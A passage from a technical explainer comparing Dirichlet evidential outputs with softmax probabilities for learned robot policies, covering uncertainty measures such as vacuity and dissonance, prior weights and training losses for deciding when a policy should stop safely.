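# Dirichlet evidential outputs and softmax probabilities: how a learned policy can represent having no evidence, and stop safely

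## What must a learned policy know before it can stop safely?

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In robotics and other control problems, it is now often a neural network trained on recorded behaviour. Such a network tends to work in situations that resemble the recordings, but elsewhere its output can be more or less arbitrary. Engineers would therefore like the network to output both an action and a measure of how relevant its training data is to the current situation, so that a robot can stop or hand over control when the data is barely relevant. The usual output layer, softmax, turns the network's scores into probabilities that sum to one. An alternative, the Dirichlet output, is meant to also show how much evidence lies behind those probabilities. Engineers then need to know whether it does, and whether stopping when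 the evidence is low makes a machine safer.

A small experiment in Huang's *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) shows a simple case of the difficulty. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal. It sees only the 5 × 5 patch of cells around it and can move only up, down, left or right. Each training episode consists of four snapshots from a walk down a corridor. The first shows a sign on the left or right wall, the next two show bare floor, and the last shows a wall directly ahead, where the agent has to turn the way the sign indicated. A softmax network with a memory component succeeded on all 1,000 mazes held back from training. Huang then put an obstacle in the agent's path, encoded in an input channel that had never carried a signal during training. In every trial the network selected one of its moves and the agent crashed.

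The same weights produced the perfect score and the crashes, so a high success rate on familiar mazes gave no warning. None of the four moves means "stay put", so a controller that always executes the top-ranked move has to move. The crashes therefore show what happens without a stopping rule, but leave open whether softmax probabilities could have supported one.

### From demonstrations to actions

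The network in this example is a classifier, which assigns each input to one item on a fixed list, here four moves. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each move. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields four positive numbers that add to one. It does this whether the input shows an ordinary corridor or an obstacle that was absent from the training data.

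Huang trained the network by behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. An expert, here an algorithm that sees the whole map, acts while a recorder stores pairs of observations and actions. An optimiser then adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the expert's actions. Training minimises the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a after observation o. A pair's loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same objective with the history and the task as further inputs. Much of the method's popularity comes from the fact that it needs no hand-written reward function and turns control into ordinary supervised learning.

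The training loss averages over recorded observations only, so training does not directly constrain the policy's output for an observation the expert never had. That output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

A policy can arrive at such observations through its own mistakes. Its actions change what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. If a slightly crooked grasp leaves a cup tilted in a way that no demonstrator left it, the policy's next action is less reliable, and the error can grow. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs in use have a different distribution from those in training, although the right response to each input is the same. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the main obstacles to trustworthy deployment of cloned policies.

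Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how one mistake can lead to many more. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε on the states an expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. In the worst case, the first mistake, which can come at any step, leads to states where the policy errs at every remaining step, and the expected number can grow to the order of T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, Tε is 0.1 mistakes per run and T²ε is 10. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label each state it reaches with the correct action, and retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset.

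Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the logarithmic loss described above can reduce the quadratic growth to linear. Their result requires a deterministic expert, a class of networks that includes the expert's policy, and the same parameters at every time step. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as the task got longer. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can have error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. They also found that more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth.

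So a policy with four discrete moves may drift very little in the mazes it was built for. But all of these results assume that the learner operates in the same environment as the expert, so they don't cover Huang's obstacle, which did not arise from any earlier mistake. In *SAFARI*, Di Palo and Johns (2020) attribute trouble in cloned robot policies to demonstrations that cover too little and errors that compound. Either can give the network an out-of-distribution input, which is a kind of input the training data did not cover. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats such inputs as inevitable in the real world, where nobody fully controls the conditions.

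### Two junctions that look alike

Suppose a policy reaches a junction and assigns probability 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right. This could happen in at least two ways.

Suppose a policy gives left and right equal probability at two junctions. Experts have passed the first a thousand times and gone left about half the time, and both ways lead to the goal. The even split accurately describes what experts do, and a thousand more demonstrations would only confirm it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task. Nobody has ever been to the second junction, so the even split there is an accident of extrapolation, and the network might just as easily have returned 0.95 for left. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which suitable data could reduce. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, explains that someone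 who knew the true probabilities exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remained possible.

The difference matters when deciding whether to stop. A robot gains nothing by halting at the well-travelled junction, where either turn is fine, but halting may be the best thing it can do at the unvisited one. *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (2017) draws the same contrast for steering a car, where high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty points to several possible steering angles, and the reverse pattern points to missing training data. The two are not always easy to distinguish in practice. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) used an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. The models' predictions varied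 widely over part of the motion, and it was unclear whether this was because there were many good ways to make the stitch or because the models had no basis for choosing one.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) has become the field's standard treatment of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The distinction is less clear than the two junctions suggest, partly because it depends on what the model takes as input. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the label makes sense only within a given model of the situation.

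In Huang's maze, networks without memory succeeded only about 65% of the time, because at the final wall the sign is out of view and the current snapshot doesn't show which way to turn. Huang calls the resulting uncertainty epistemic. By the definition above it looks aleatoric, at least for a network that receives only the current snapshot, because more snapshots of the same wall would not help. Adding memory removed the uncertainty completely.

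Whether more data helps depends on how it is obtained. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that uncertainty can be non-aleatoric and still remain after any amount of data from the deployment distribution, even though a single observation obtained in some other way would eliminate it. The obstacle in the maze is a similar case. A million more demonstrations in corridors without obstacles would leave the policy no better prepared for it, but a few with the obstacle present might be enough.

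Researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in conflicting ways. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes this to the scheme itself, which has only two concepts where machine learning needs more. According to *Position* (2026), the conflicts get worse for out-of-distribution inputs, which matter most here. That paper cites a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, for one common family of methods, the scores meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty detected such inputs better than the epistemic scores did. A score labelled "epistemic" may therefore fail to rise at the unvisited junction, and only a test can show whether it rises.

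### Signal, rule and fallback

Stopping safely requires a signal that rises when the policy lacks knowledge, a rule that acts on the signal in time, and a safe fallback. A fallback is a conservative action that replaces the policy's choice, such as halting, retreating, or handing over to a person or a simpler controller. Any of these three parts can fail even when the other two work.

Several kinds of signal already exist. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains ten networks on the same pendulum task and uses the variance of their proposed actions as a measure of doubt. Di Palo and Johns trained a separate network to clean up artificially corrupted states, expecting it to do this badly for states unlike its training data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and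 compares its internal representation of a scene with stored representations from the demonstrations. The score is close to 1 when the scene is far from every stored example and close to 0 when it is very near one of them. These methods all add extra networks or a store of examples to the policy. A Dirichlet output is appealing partly because the signal would come from the policy network itself, in the same pass that produces the action.

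A gate compares the signal with a threshold and selects either the policy's action or the fallback. Menda and colleagues designed a version for use during training, in which the learner keeps control only while its doubt is below a threshold and its action is within a set distance of the expert's. After deployment there is usually no expert to compare with, so the gate must rely on the doubt condition alone.

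Their case for gating on doubt assumes that experts avoid danger, so states unlike the demonstrations are probably closer to failure. This is plausible for a car near a wall but less so for a robot arm in a kitchen with new wallpaper, and Keller and colleagues stress that unfamiliarity does not imply failure. One response is to assess novelty and the risk of failure separately. ThriftyDAgger, which Gao and colleagues describe, requests human help when a state is novel, as measured by disagreement in an ensemble, or when the estimated probability of completing the task is low.

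The choice of threshold depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated policy gives its chosen actions a probability of 0.8, about 80% of those actions should be right. Good calibration on familiar inputs does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones, where a designer most needs the threshold to be reliable.

A warning signal must also come early enough to act on. Even an accurate signal is useless if it rises only after the gripper has hit the table. Di Palo and Johns use a learned model of the environment to predict the states that the policy would reach over the next few steps. Their system averages the unfamiliarity score over those states and stops the robot if the average exceeds a threshold. It therefore depends on a second learned model, whose predictions may also be poor in unfamiliar situations.

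In a grid world with a stationary obstacle, an agent can stop safely by standing still, but a legged robot may fall when it stops. Sun, Pan and colleagues note in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) that cutting the power makes a humanoid fall over, so an emergency stop has to run a controller that keeps the robot balanced until it reaches a stable pose. Whether this works depends on the robot's state when the controller takes over. Long, Abbeel and colleagues add in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) that in some states, such as during a fast run or with both feet off the ground, forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall.

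For such machines, "in time" means while the fallback can still work, and a measure of familiarity does not show whether it can. A sprinting robot may have no safe way to stop, even in a state that its training data covers thoroughly. A robot standing still can stop safely when it faces an object unlike anything in its demonstrations.

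## What does a Dirichlet output add?

A softmax layer can return the same even split at the well-travelled junction and at the unvisited one. A Dirichlet output describes a range of probability vectors instead of a single one. The centre of the range gives the action probabilities, and the width can differ between the two junctions even when the centre is the same.

### A distribution over probabilities

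Suppose a robot has K actions, and the vector p = (p₁, …, p_K) lists the probability that an expert would take each of them. The possible vectors form a simplex, the set of all lists of K nonnegative numbers that add to one. With three actions it is a triangle with one action at each corner. The Dirichlet distribution gives every point of the simplex a density:

D(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) × p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1)

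The K positive numbers α₁ to α_K are the concentration parameters, and B(α) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. If every parameter equals 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so no probability vector is more plausible than any other. Raising one parameter moves the density towards that action's corner, while raising all of them together concentrates it around a single point.

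The sum of the parameters α_k is the Dirichlet strength, S. The mean probability of action k is m_k = α_k/S, and the variance of that probability is m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1). The mean therefore depends only on the ratios between the parameters, and S controls the spread around it. Multiplying every parameter by ten leaves the mean unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to roughly a third.

The parameters can also be read as counts. If we start with a flat Dirichlet and see an expert choose action k, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by p_k, the probability of that observation. This raises the exponent of p_k by one, so the result is another Dirichlet with α_k increased by one. If the expert takes action 1 eight times, (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (9, 1, 1, 1). Each parameter is the number of times the expert took that action, plus the initial 1.

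An evidential network outputs such numbers without counting anything. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) replaced the softmax layer of an image classifier with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative. They treated each output as the evidence e_k for one class and set α_k = e_k + 1. An output of 8 for a class then plays the same role as eight observations of it, but the formula does not guarantee that a trained network's outputs can be validly interpreted this way.

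### Belief in no action in particular

The vocabulary of evidence comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, which has to divide all its weight among the individual options. Dempster–Shafer theory can also place belief on a set of options, including the set of all of them. Belief on the whole set favours no option over another, so it amounts to "I don't know". *Belief Calculus* describes this explicit treatment of ignorance as the approach's main advantage.

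Audun Jøsang's subjective logic uses a simplified version. In its basic form, an opinion consists of a belief mass b_k for each option, an uncertainty mass u for the whole set, and a base rate a_k, which is the probability of an option before any evidence arrives. The belief masses and u add to one. The ordinary probability of option k is b_k + a_k·u, which divides u among the options according to their base rates. Jøsang's tutorial *Subjective Logic* (2016) gives an example with belief 0.4 for a statement, 0.2 against it, uncertainty 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9. The statement's probability is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76, and almost half of that comes from the base rate.

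Jøsang calls an opinion vacuous if u = 1 and dogmatic if u = 0. Dogmatic opinions are equivalent to plain probabilities. A softmax output is always dogmatic in this sense because it has no term for u.

Translating between opinions and Dirichlet distributions takes two formulas. With equal base rates and α_k = e_k + 1, they are

b_k = e_k/S and u = K/S.

S is the total evidence plus K, so the masses sum to (total evidence + K)/S = 1. The masses also determine the evidence, since e_k = K·b_k/u. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) states as a theorem that each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet once the base rates and the weight of the prior are fixed. A dogmatic opinion, with u = 0, would need infinite evidence. Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes, belief 0.8 in one of them and u = 0.2. The strength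 must be 10/0.2 = 50, so the evidence for that class is 0.8 × 50 = 40, and its parameter is 41. Its mean probability is 41/50 = 0.82, which is the belief of 0.8 plus a tenth of the uncertainty mass.

The vacuity, u, equals 1 when there is no evidence and falls to one half when the total evidence equals K. It does not depend on how the evidence is divided among the actions. Since u is K divided by S, subjective logic adds an interpretation to the Dirichlet but no further information.

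### Four outputs, two sets of probabilities

The table shows four possible outputs of a policy with four actions.

| α | Total evidence | Mean probabilities | Strength S | Vacuity u | Standard deviation of p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 each | 4 | 1 | 0.19 |
| (26, 26, 26, 26) | 100 | 0.25 each | 104 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 0.75, then 0.083 each | 12 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
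| (90, 10, 10, 10) | 116 | 0.75, then 0.083 each | 120 | 0.033 | 0.04 |

A controller that uses only the means cannot distinguish (1, 1, 1, 1) from (26, 26, 26, 26), or (9, 1, 1, 1) from (90, 10, 10, 10). Vacuity differs within each pair. For example, a gate that stops the robot whenever vacuity exceeds 0.2 would stop it at (1, 1, 1, 1) and (9, 1, 1, 1) and let the policy act in the other two cases.

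One of those two is (26, 26, 26, 26), where the policy has no preference among its actions. Acting is fine there if all four actions lead to the goal, as at the well-travelled junction, but not if only one does and the observation doesn't show which. Low vacuity means only that the network outputs a lot of evidence, which may not favour any one action.

Researchers use several other quantities for similar purposes. Here they are for the same outputs, with natural logarithms throughout.

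| α | Vacuity | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.386 | 0.303 | −1.79 | 0 |
| (26, 26, 26, 26) | 0.038 | 1.386 | 0.014 | −5.52 | 0.96 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.837 | 0.106 | −4.48 | 0 |
| (90, 10, 10, 10) | 0.033 | 0.837 | 0.012 | −6.89 | 0.21 |

**Entropy of the mean** is −Σ m_k log m_k, which is largest when the mean probabilities are equal. It depends only on the mean, so, like the controller above, it can't distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) gives a three-class example in which (50, 50, 50) and (1, 1, 1) have equal entropy. Much of the literature, including *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), calls this entropy "total uncertainty", but Sensoy and colleagues use the same phrase for u =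 1. The output (26, 26, 26, 26) therefore has the maximum total uncertainty in the first sense and very little in the second.

**Mutual information** is the entropy of the mean probability vector minus the average entropy of the vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. It is close to zero when those vectors are nearly identical and grows as they spread out, because individual vectors then tend to have lower entropy than their mean. For (1, 1, 1, 1), the average entropy is 1.083 and the mutual information is 0.303. For (26, 26, 26, 26), they are 1.372 and 0.014. Many authors use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

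For a Dirichlet, mutual information and vacuity measure nearly the same thing. Toure and Stephens approximate mutual information by dividing each class's variance by its mean, summing over classes, and halving the result. Substituting the Dirichlet variance gives (K − 1)/(2(S + 1)), which does not depend on the mean. For the four rows, the approximation gives 0.300, 0.014, 0.115 and 0.012, close to the exact values. A vacuity threshold is easier to interpret, though, because vacuity with no evidence is 1 for any number of actions, while mutual information is 0.303 for four actions and 0.418 for a hundred.

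Mutual information, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, is about twenty times higher for an unfamiliar input, (1, 1, 1, 1), than for one with conflicting evidence, (26, 26, 26, 26). A suitable threshold would therefore separate them easily, at least when mutual information is computed from the Dirichlet itself. This is hard to reconcile with *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which argues that mutual information cannot distinguish the two cases because it is low for both. It is indeed well below the entropy in both cases, but the two values still differ enough to be told apart.

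**Differential entropy** measures how spread out the density is over the simplex. It can be negative because a density can exceed 1. The flat Dirichlet over four actions has density 6 everywhere, so its differential entropy is −log 6 = −1.79, the highest possible value. Every other Dirichlet over four actions has a lower differential entropy, and the gap equals its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

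Differential entropy puts the four outputs in the same order as vacuity, but the two orders can differ because differential entropy also falls as the mean becomes more lopsided. For example, the output (45, 5, 5, 5) has less evidence than (26, 26, 26, 26), with 56 units against 100, but it also has a lower differential entropy, at −5.94 against −5.52. A gate based on differential entropy would treat the output with less evidence as the safer one.

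**Dissonance** measures conflict within the evidence. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes it from vacuity, which reflects missing evidence. In the formula that Zhao and colleagues use, the balance between two belief masses b_i and b_j is 1 − |b_i − b_j|/(b_i + b_j), which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if one of them is zero. For each action, the formula averages its balance with every other action, weighted by the other actions' belief masses. Dissonance is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by the action's own belief mass.

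For (26, 26, 26, 26), every pair of actions is perfectly balanced, so dissonance equals the total belief, 0.96. It is zero for (9, 1, 1, 1), where only one action has any evidence, and by definition when there is no evidence. For (90, 10, 10, 10) it is 0.21, because the three less likely actions have 9 units of evidence each.

Zhao and colleagues proved that vacuity and dissonance never add up to more than one, and tested both on six datasets in which a network classifies the nodes of a graph. Vacuity was best at identifying unfamiliar nodes, and dissonance was best at identifying nodes that the network had misclassified. These results fit the definitions, though neither measure matches the older distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty exactly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes vacuity as often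 synonymous with epistemic uncertainty, but dissonance as a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric elements.

### How heavy should the prior be?

The 1 in α = e + 1 is a choice. The general form in subjective logic is α_k = e_k + a_k·W, where a_k is the base rate of option k and W is the prior weight, the number of imaginary observations the base rates count as. If the base rates are equal and the density has to be flat when there is no evidence, every parameter must start at 1, so W must equal K, the number of options. For two options, W = 2, the value in Jøsang's tutorial.

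The prior therefore gets heavier as the number of actions grows. *R-EDL* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) gives an example with 100 classes, where a network outputs 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others. The mean probability of that class is only 101/200, or about 0.5, and vacuity is also 0.5. With four classes, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.97 and a vacuity of 0.04. A policy that divides a steering angle into 100 bins would face the same problem, and a threshold that suits four actions could make it stop almost all the time.

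Statisticians have faced this tension outside deep learning. *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (2022) proposes a prior weight that changes dynamically so that the prior is flat but does not outweigh new observations when there are many options. De Campos and Benavoli, in *Inference with Multinomial Data*, argue for weaker priors when estimating probabilities from ordinary counts.

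R-EDL sets α_k = e_k + λ and tunes λ, which equals W/K, like any other training setting. With λ = 0.1, the 100-class example gives a probability of 100.1/110 = 0.91 and a vacuity of 10/110 = 0.09. The method also drops a term from the training loss, but one of the paper's comparisons isolates the effect of λ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 88.5% with λ = 1 and 90.1% with λ = 0.1. The score for telling these photographs apart from pictures of house numbers rose from 83.2 to 85.0 out of 100. That gain is modest, given standard deviations of about 1.2 over five runs, but the standard prior is not very heavy with only ten classes.

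When there is no evidence, a smaller λ concentrates the density near the edges and corners of the simplex instead of leaving it flat. This amounts to assuming that one or a few actions are almost certainly right, without any indication of which.

Changing the prior weight to λ also affects vacuity. The R-EDL paper keeps u = K/S, but with no evidence S is now λK, so u is 10 when λ = 0.1. The follow-up by Chen and colleagues uses u = λK/S, which restores the maximum of 1. Both formulas rank outputs identically, but a threshold chosen for one is wrong for the other.

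Evidence also has no fixed scale. In the follow-up's tests on CIFAR-10, a standard evidential network assigned the correct class 283 units of evidence on average. A network with the relaxed prior and loss assigned it 70, although both were trained with the same penalty on evidence for wrong classes. A threshold copied from one evidential network to another may therefore give a very different stopping rule.

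### What a Dirichlet cannot express

A standard Dirichlet output cannot represent evidence that supports a group of actions without favouring any one of them. Jøsang and colleagues call this vagueness and give the example of a colour-blind person who can see that a ball is red or green, rather than black or white, but not which of the two it is. Similarly, a robot might detect that the way ahead and the way back are blocked, without detecting which side is open. The standard output has to split this evidence between left and right, which produces high dissonance, as if some observations had supported left and others right.

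*Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) restores the missing part of Dempster–Shafer theory by allowing evidence for sets of classes. When the classes are actions, the number of sets that contain more than one action but not all of them grows from ten with four actions to more than a million with twenty.

A Dirichlet also cannot represent two separate clusters of plausible probability vectors. When all its parameters are at least 1, as they are in the standard form, the density is either flat in some directions or has a single peak. Suppose a robot sees an unfamiliar sign that means either "turn left" or "turn right", and experts obey signs about 90% of the time. The plausible probability vectors for left and right are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with nothing in between. The Dirichlet (10, 10) has the correct mean but peaks at (0.5, 0.5),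 which is implausible. The Dirichlet (1, 1) spreads its density evenly over all possible vectors. Parameters below 1 produce two peaks here, but at the extremes (1, 0) and (0, 1).

*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets. The network outputs the usual parameters α, a weight w_k for each class, and a number τ. Component k is a Dirichlet whose parameters are α with τ added to α_k. For the sign, α = (2, 2), τ = 16 and equal weights would give a mixture of Dirichlets with parameters (18, 2) and (2, 18), whose means are the two plausible vectors.

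Like (10, 10), this mixture has a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and parameters that total 20. But the standard deviation of the probability of turning left is 0.41 for the mixture and 0.11 for (10, 10). A gate based only on the total could not distinguish the two. Yoon and Kim therefore measure epistemic uncertainty by the summed variance of the class probabilities.

The model was trained on handwritten digits, including ambiguous ones. For a 9 that resembles a 7, it produced separate peaks for the two digits, while a standard evidential network produced a single peak. It also separated digits from pictures of clothing better, scoring 99.8 out of 100 compared with 92.2.

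The mixture itself probably accounts for only a small part of that gain. Yoon and Kim also tested their model with τ = 1 and mixture weights proportional to α, which they prove gives an ordinary Dirichlet, and it scored 97.9. The rest of the gain seems to come from other differences between the two networks, such as the function that produces α and a constraint on the size of the network's weights.

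The same special case shows that a mixture does not always have several peaks. The ordinary Dirichlet has K nonzero weights but at most one peak in the standard form, which contradicts Yoon and Kim's statement that the number of peaks equals the number of nonzero weights. The components also share α and τ, and each can shift only towards its own corner. If the plausible vectors for four actions were (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4), the mixture could not represent them either.

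## How does a network learn how much evidence to report?

A recorded demonstration pairs an observation with an action but includes no target for how much evidence the network should report. The network has to learn this from the training loss or from something the designer adds, such as examples labelled as unfamiliar or a measure of how densely the training data covers each kind of input.

### The original recipe

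Sensoy and colleagues set α = e + 1, where the evidence e cannot be negative. They turned the network's raw scores into evidence with the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. Common alternatives are softplus, log(1 + exp(score)), and the plain exponential, exp(score).

They derived three possible losses for an example whose correct class is c. The marginal likelihood loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's average probability under the Dirichlet, α_c/S, which equals log S − log α_c. This is the usual softmax loss applied to the mean probabilities, so multiplying every Dirichlet parameter by ten leaves it unchanged.

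The expected cross-entropy takes the logarithm before averaging. It equals ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), where ψ is the digamma function. For whole-number parameters, this is the sum 1/α_c + 1/(α_c + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1).

The expected squared error compares probability vectors with the label, written as y_k = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its average over the Dirichlet is

Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1).

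The left-hand sum is the error of the mean, and the right-hand sum is the spread around it. Sensoy and colleagues chose this loss because the other two produced excessive belief and less stable results in their experiments. They left the theoretical explanation to future work.

A network can fit its training data well and still report evidence for the wrong classes. Suppose a network for handwritten digits treats a large circular stroke as evidence for a 0, and a few sixes contain the same stroke. Reducing that evidence would help with the sixes but hurt on the far more numerous zeros, so the network may keep it. Sensoy and colleagues wanted total evidence to shrink to zero on examples that the network cannot classify, so they added a penalty. To compute it, they set the correct class's parameter to 1, leave the others unchanged, and take the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting Dirichlet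 from the flat Dirichlet. The penalty's weight is t/10 in epoch t (the t-th pass through the training data) and stays at 1 from the tenth epoch. The weight starts small because a full penalty from the start could push the network to zero evidence on examples that it would later have learned to classify.

The table gives the losses for a few outputs with four classes, with the penalty at full weight.

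| α | Correct class | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | any | 1.386 | 1.833 | 0.900 | 0 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | first | 0.288 | 0.302 | 0.115 | 0 |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | second | 2.485 | 3.020 | 1.449 | 2.69 |
| (90, 10, 10, 10) | first | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.087 | 2.98 |
| (90, 10, 10, 10) | second | 2.485 | 2.532 | 1.420 | 6.36 |

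With zero evidence, the squared-error loss is 0.90, of which 0.75 is error and 0.15 is spread. Eight units of evidence for the first class reduce the loss to 0.115 if that class is correct. If it is wrong, the loss rises to 1.449, and the penalty brings the total to 4.14. The eight units therefore give a lower average loss than no evidence only if the first class is correct more than about 80% of the time. Without the penalty, that threshold would be 41%.

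The last two rows have the same mean probabilities as the two above them, but ten times the parameters. Larger parameters reduce the spread of the distribution, which lowers both the expected cross-entropy and the squared error even when the prediction is wrong. Only the penalty discourages a large total, and it excludes evidence for the correct class.

None of these terms involves an unfamiliar input. The network learns to output little evidence for training examples it cannot classify, and the method relies on this carrying over to inputs unlike any in training.

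### When zero evidence stops the learning

Zero evidence is the right output for an unfamiliar input, but it can hinder training while the network has yet to learn from many of its examples. Pandey and Yu (2023) showed in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* that a network learns nothing from an example when it outputs zero evidence for every class, even though the label gives the correct class.

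An evidential network can stop learning from an example when its raw scores are too low, because the activation function that turns scores into evidence is flat or nearly flat there. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to each raw score is the derivative of the loss with respect to the evidence, multiplied by the slope of the activation function. ReLU is flat for negative scores, so this gradient is exactly zero. The slopes of softplus and the exponential approach zero as the score falls. A softmax network does not have this problem. If it gives four classes equal probability, the gradient for the correct class's score is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so training raises that score strongly.

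Pandey and Yu demonstrated the failure with four handwritten digits. They trained a small ReLU network with the squared-error loss and no penalty. It soon classified two of the digits correctly, but its evidence for the other two fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of the 100 training steps. A softmax network learned all four. With a larger training set, updates from other examples change the same weights and may raise a stuck example's evidence above zero, but this isn't guaranteed.

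The penalty on wrong evidence cannot help, because it does not involve the correct class. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) states the same result. The penalty can also do harm by removing an example's wrong evidence before the network has found any evidence for the correct class.

Pandey and Yu therefore use the exponential activation and add the term −u × log e_c to the loss, where e_c is the evidence for the correct class. The weight u is the current vacuity, which the update treats as a constant. With the exponential activation, log e_c is the raw score of the correct class, so the new term's gradient with respect to that score is −u. The term pushes the score up most strongly when there is no evidence, and less as evidence accumulates.

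They tested the remedy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Marginal likelihood | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

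The added term improves accuracy by 33 percentage points with the squared-error loss, but by at most 0.3 points with the other two losses. Sensoy and colleagues' preferred combination of ReLU and squared error worked well on their small tasks, with 99.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, but reaches only 31.5% here. Pandey and Yu attribute the weakness of squared error to its upper limit of 2, which restricts how strongly a bad mistake can affect training. A designer could avoid most of the drop in accuracy just by choosing a different loss and activation.

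High accuracy alone does not make the total usable. Pandey and Yu also counted the training images that received an average of at most 0.01 units of evidence per class, which means a vacuity of at least 0.99. With the marginal likelihood loss and a full-strength penalty, these made up all 50,000 images for ReLU, 59% for softplus and 97% for the exponential. The added term reduced the figure to 0.06%. A gate on any of the first three networks would reject most of that network's training data. The 97% is also hard to reconcile with their theoretical argument that the exponential is the least prone to the problem.

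The added term raises evidence on training examples, so it could also raise it on unfamiliar inputs. In the paper's test, it did so only slightly. Adding the term lowered average vacuity from 0.32 to 0.27 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.77 to 0.76 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The AUROC was 88.3% with the term and 88.0% without it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is chance.

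### Training on examples labelled as unfamiliar

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) used a more direct method, training the network on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs with a target Dirichlet for each.

Malinin and Gales's network computes each parameter as α_k = exp(score_k), with no added 1. The mean probabilities are then the usual softmax probabilities, so one can read any softmax classifier as a Dirichlet network. However, adding the same constant to every score multiplies all the parameters by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary cross-entropy training therefore does not determine the strength, so they had to specify it.

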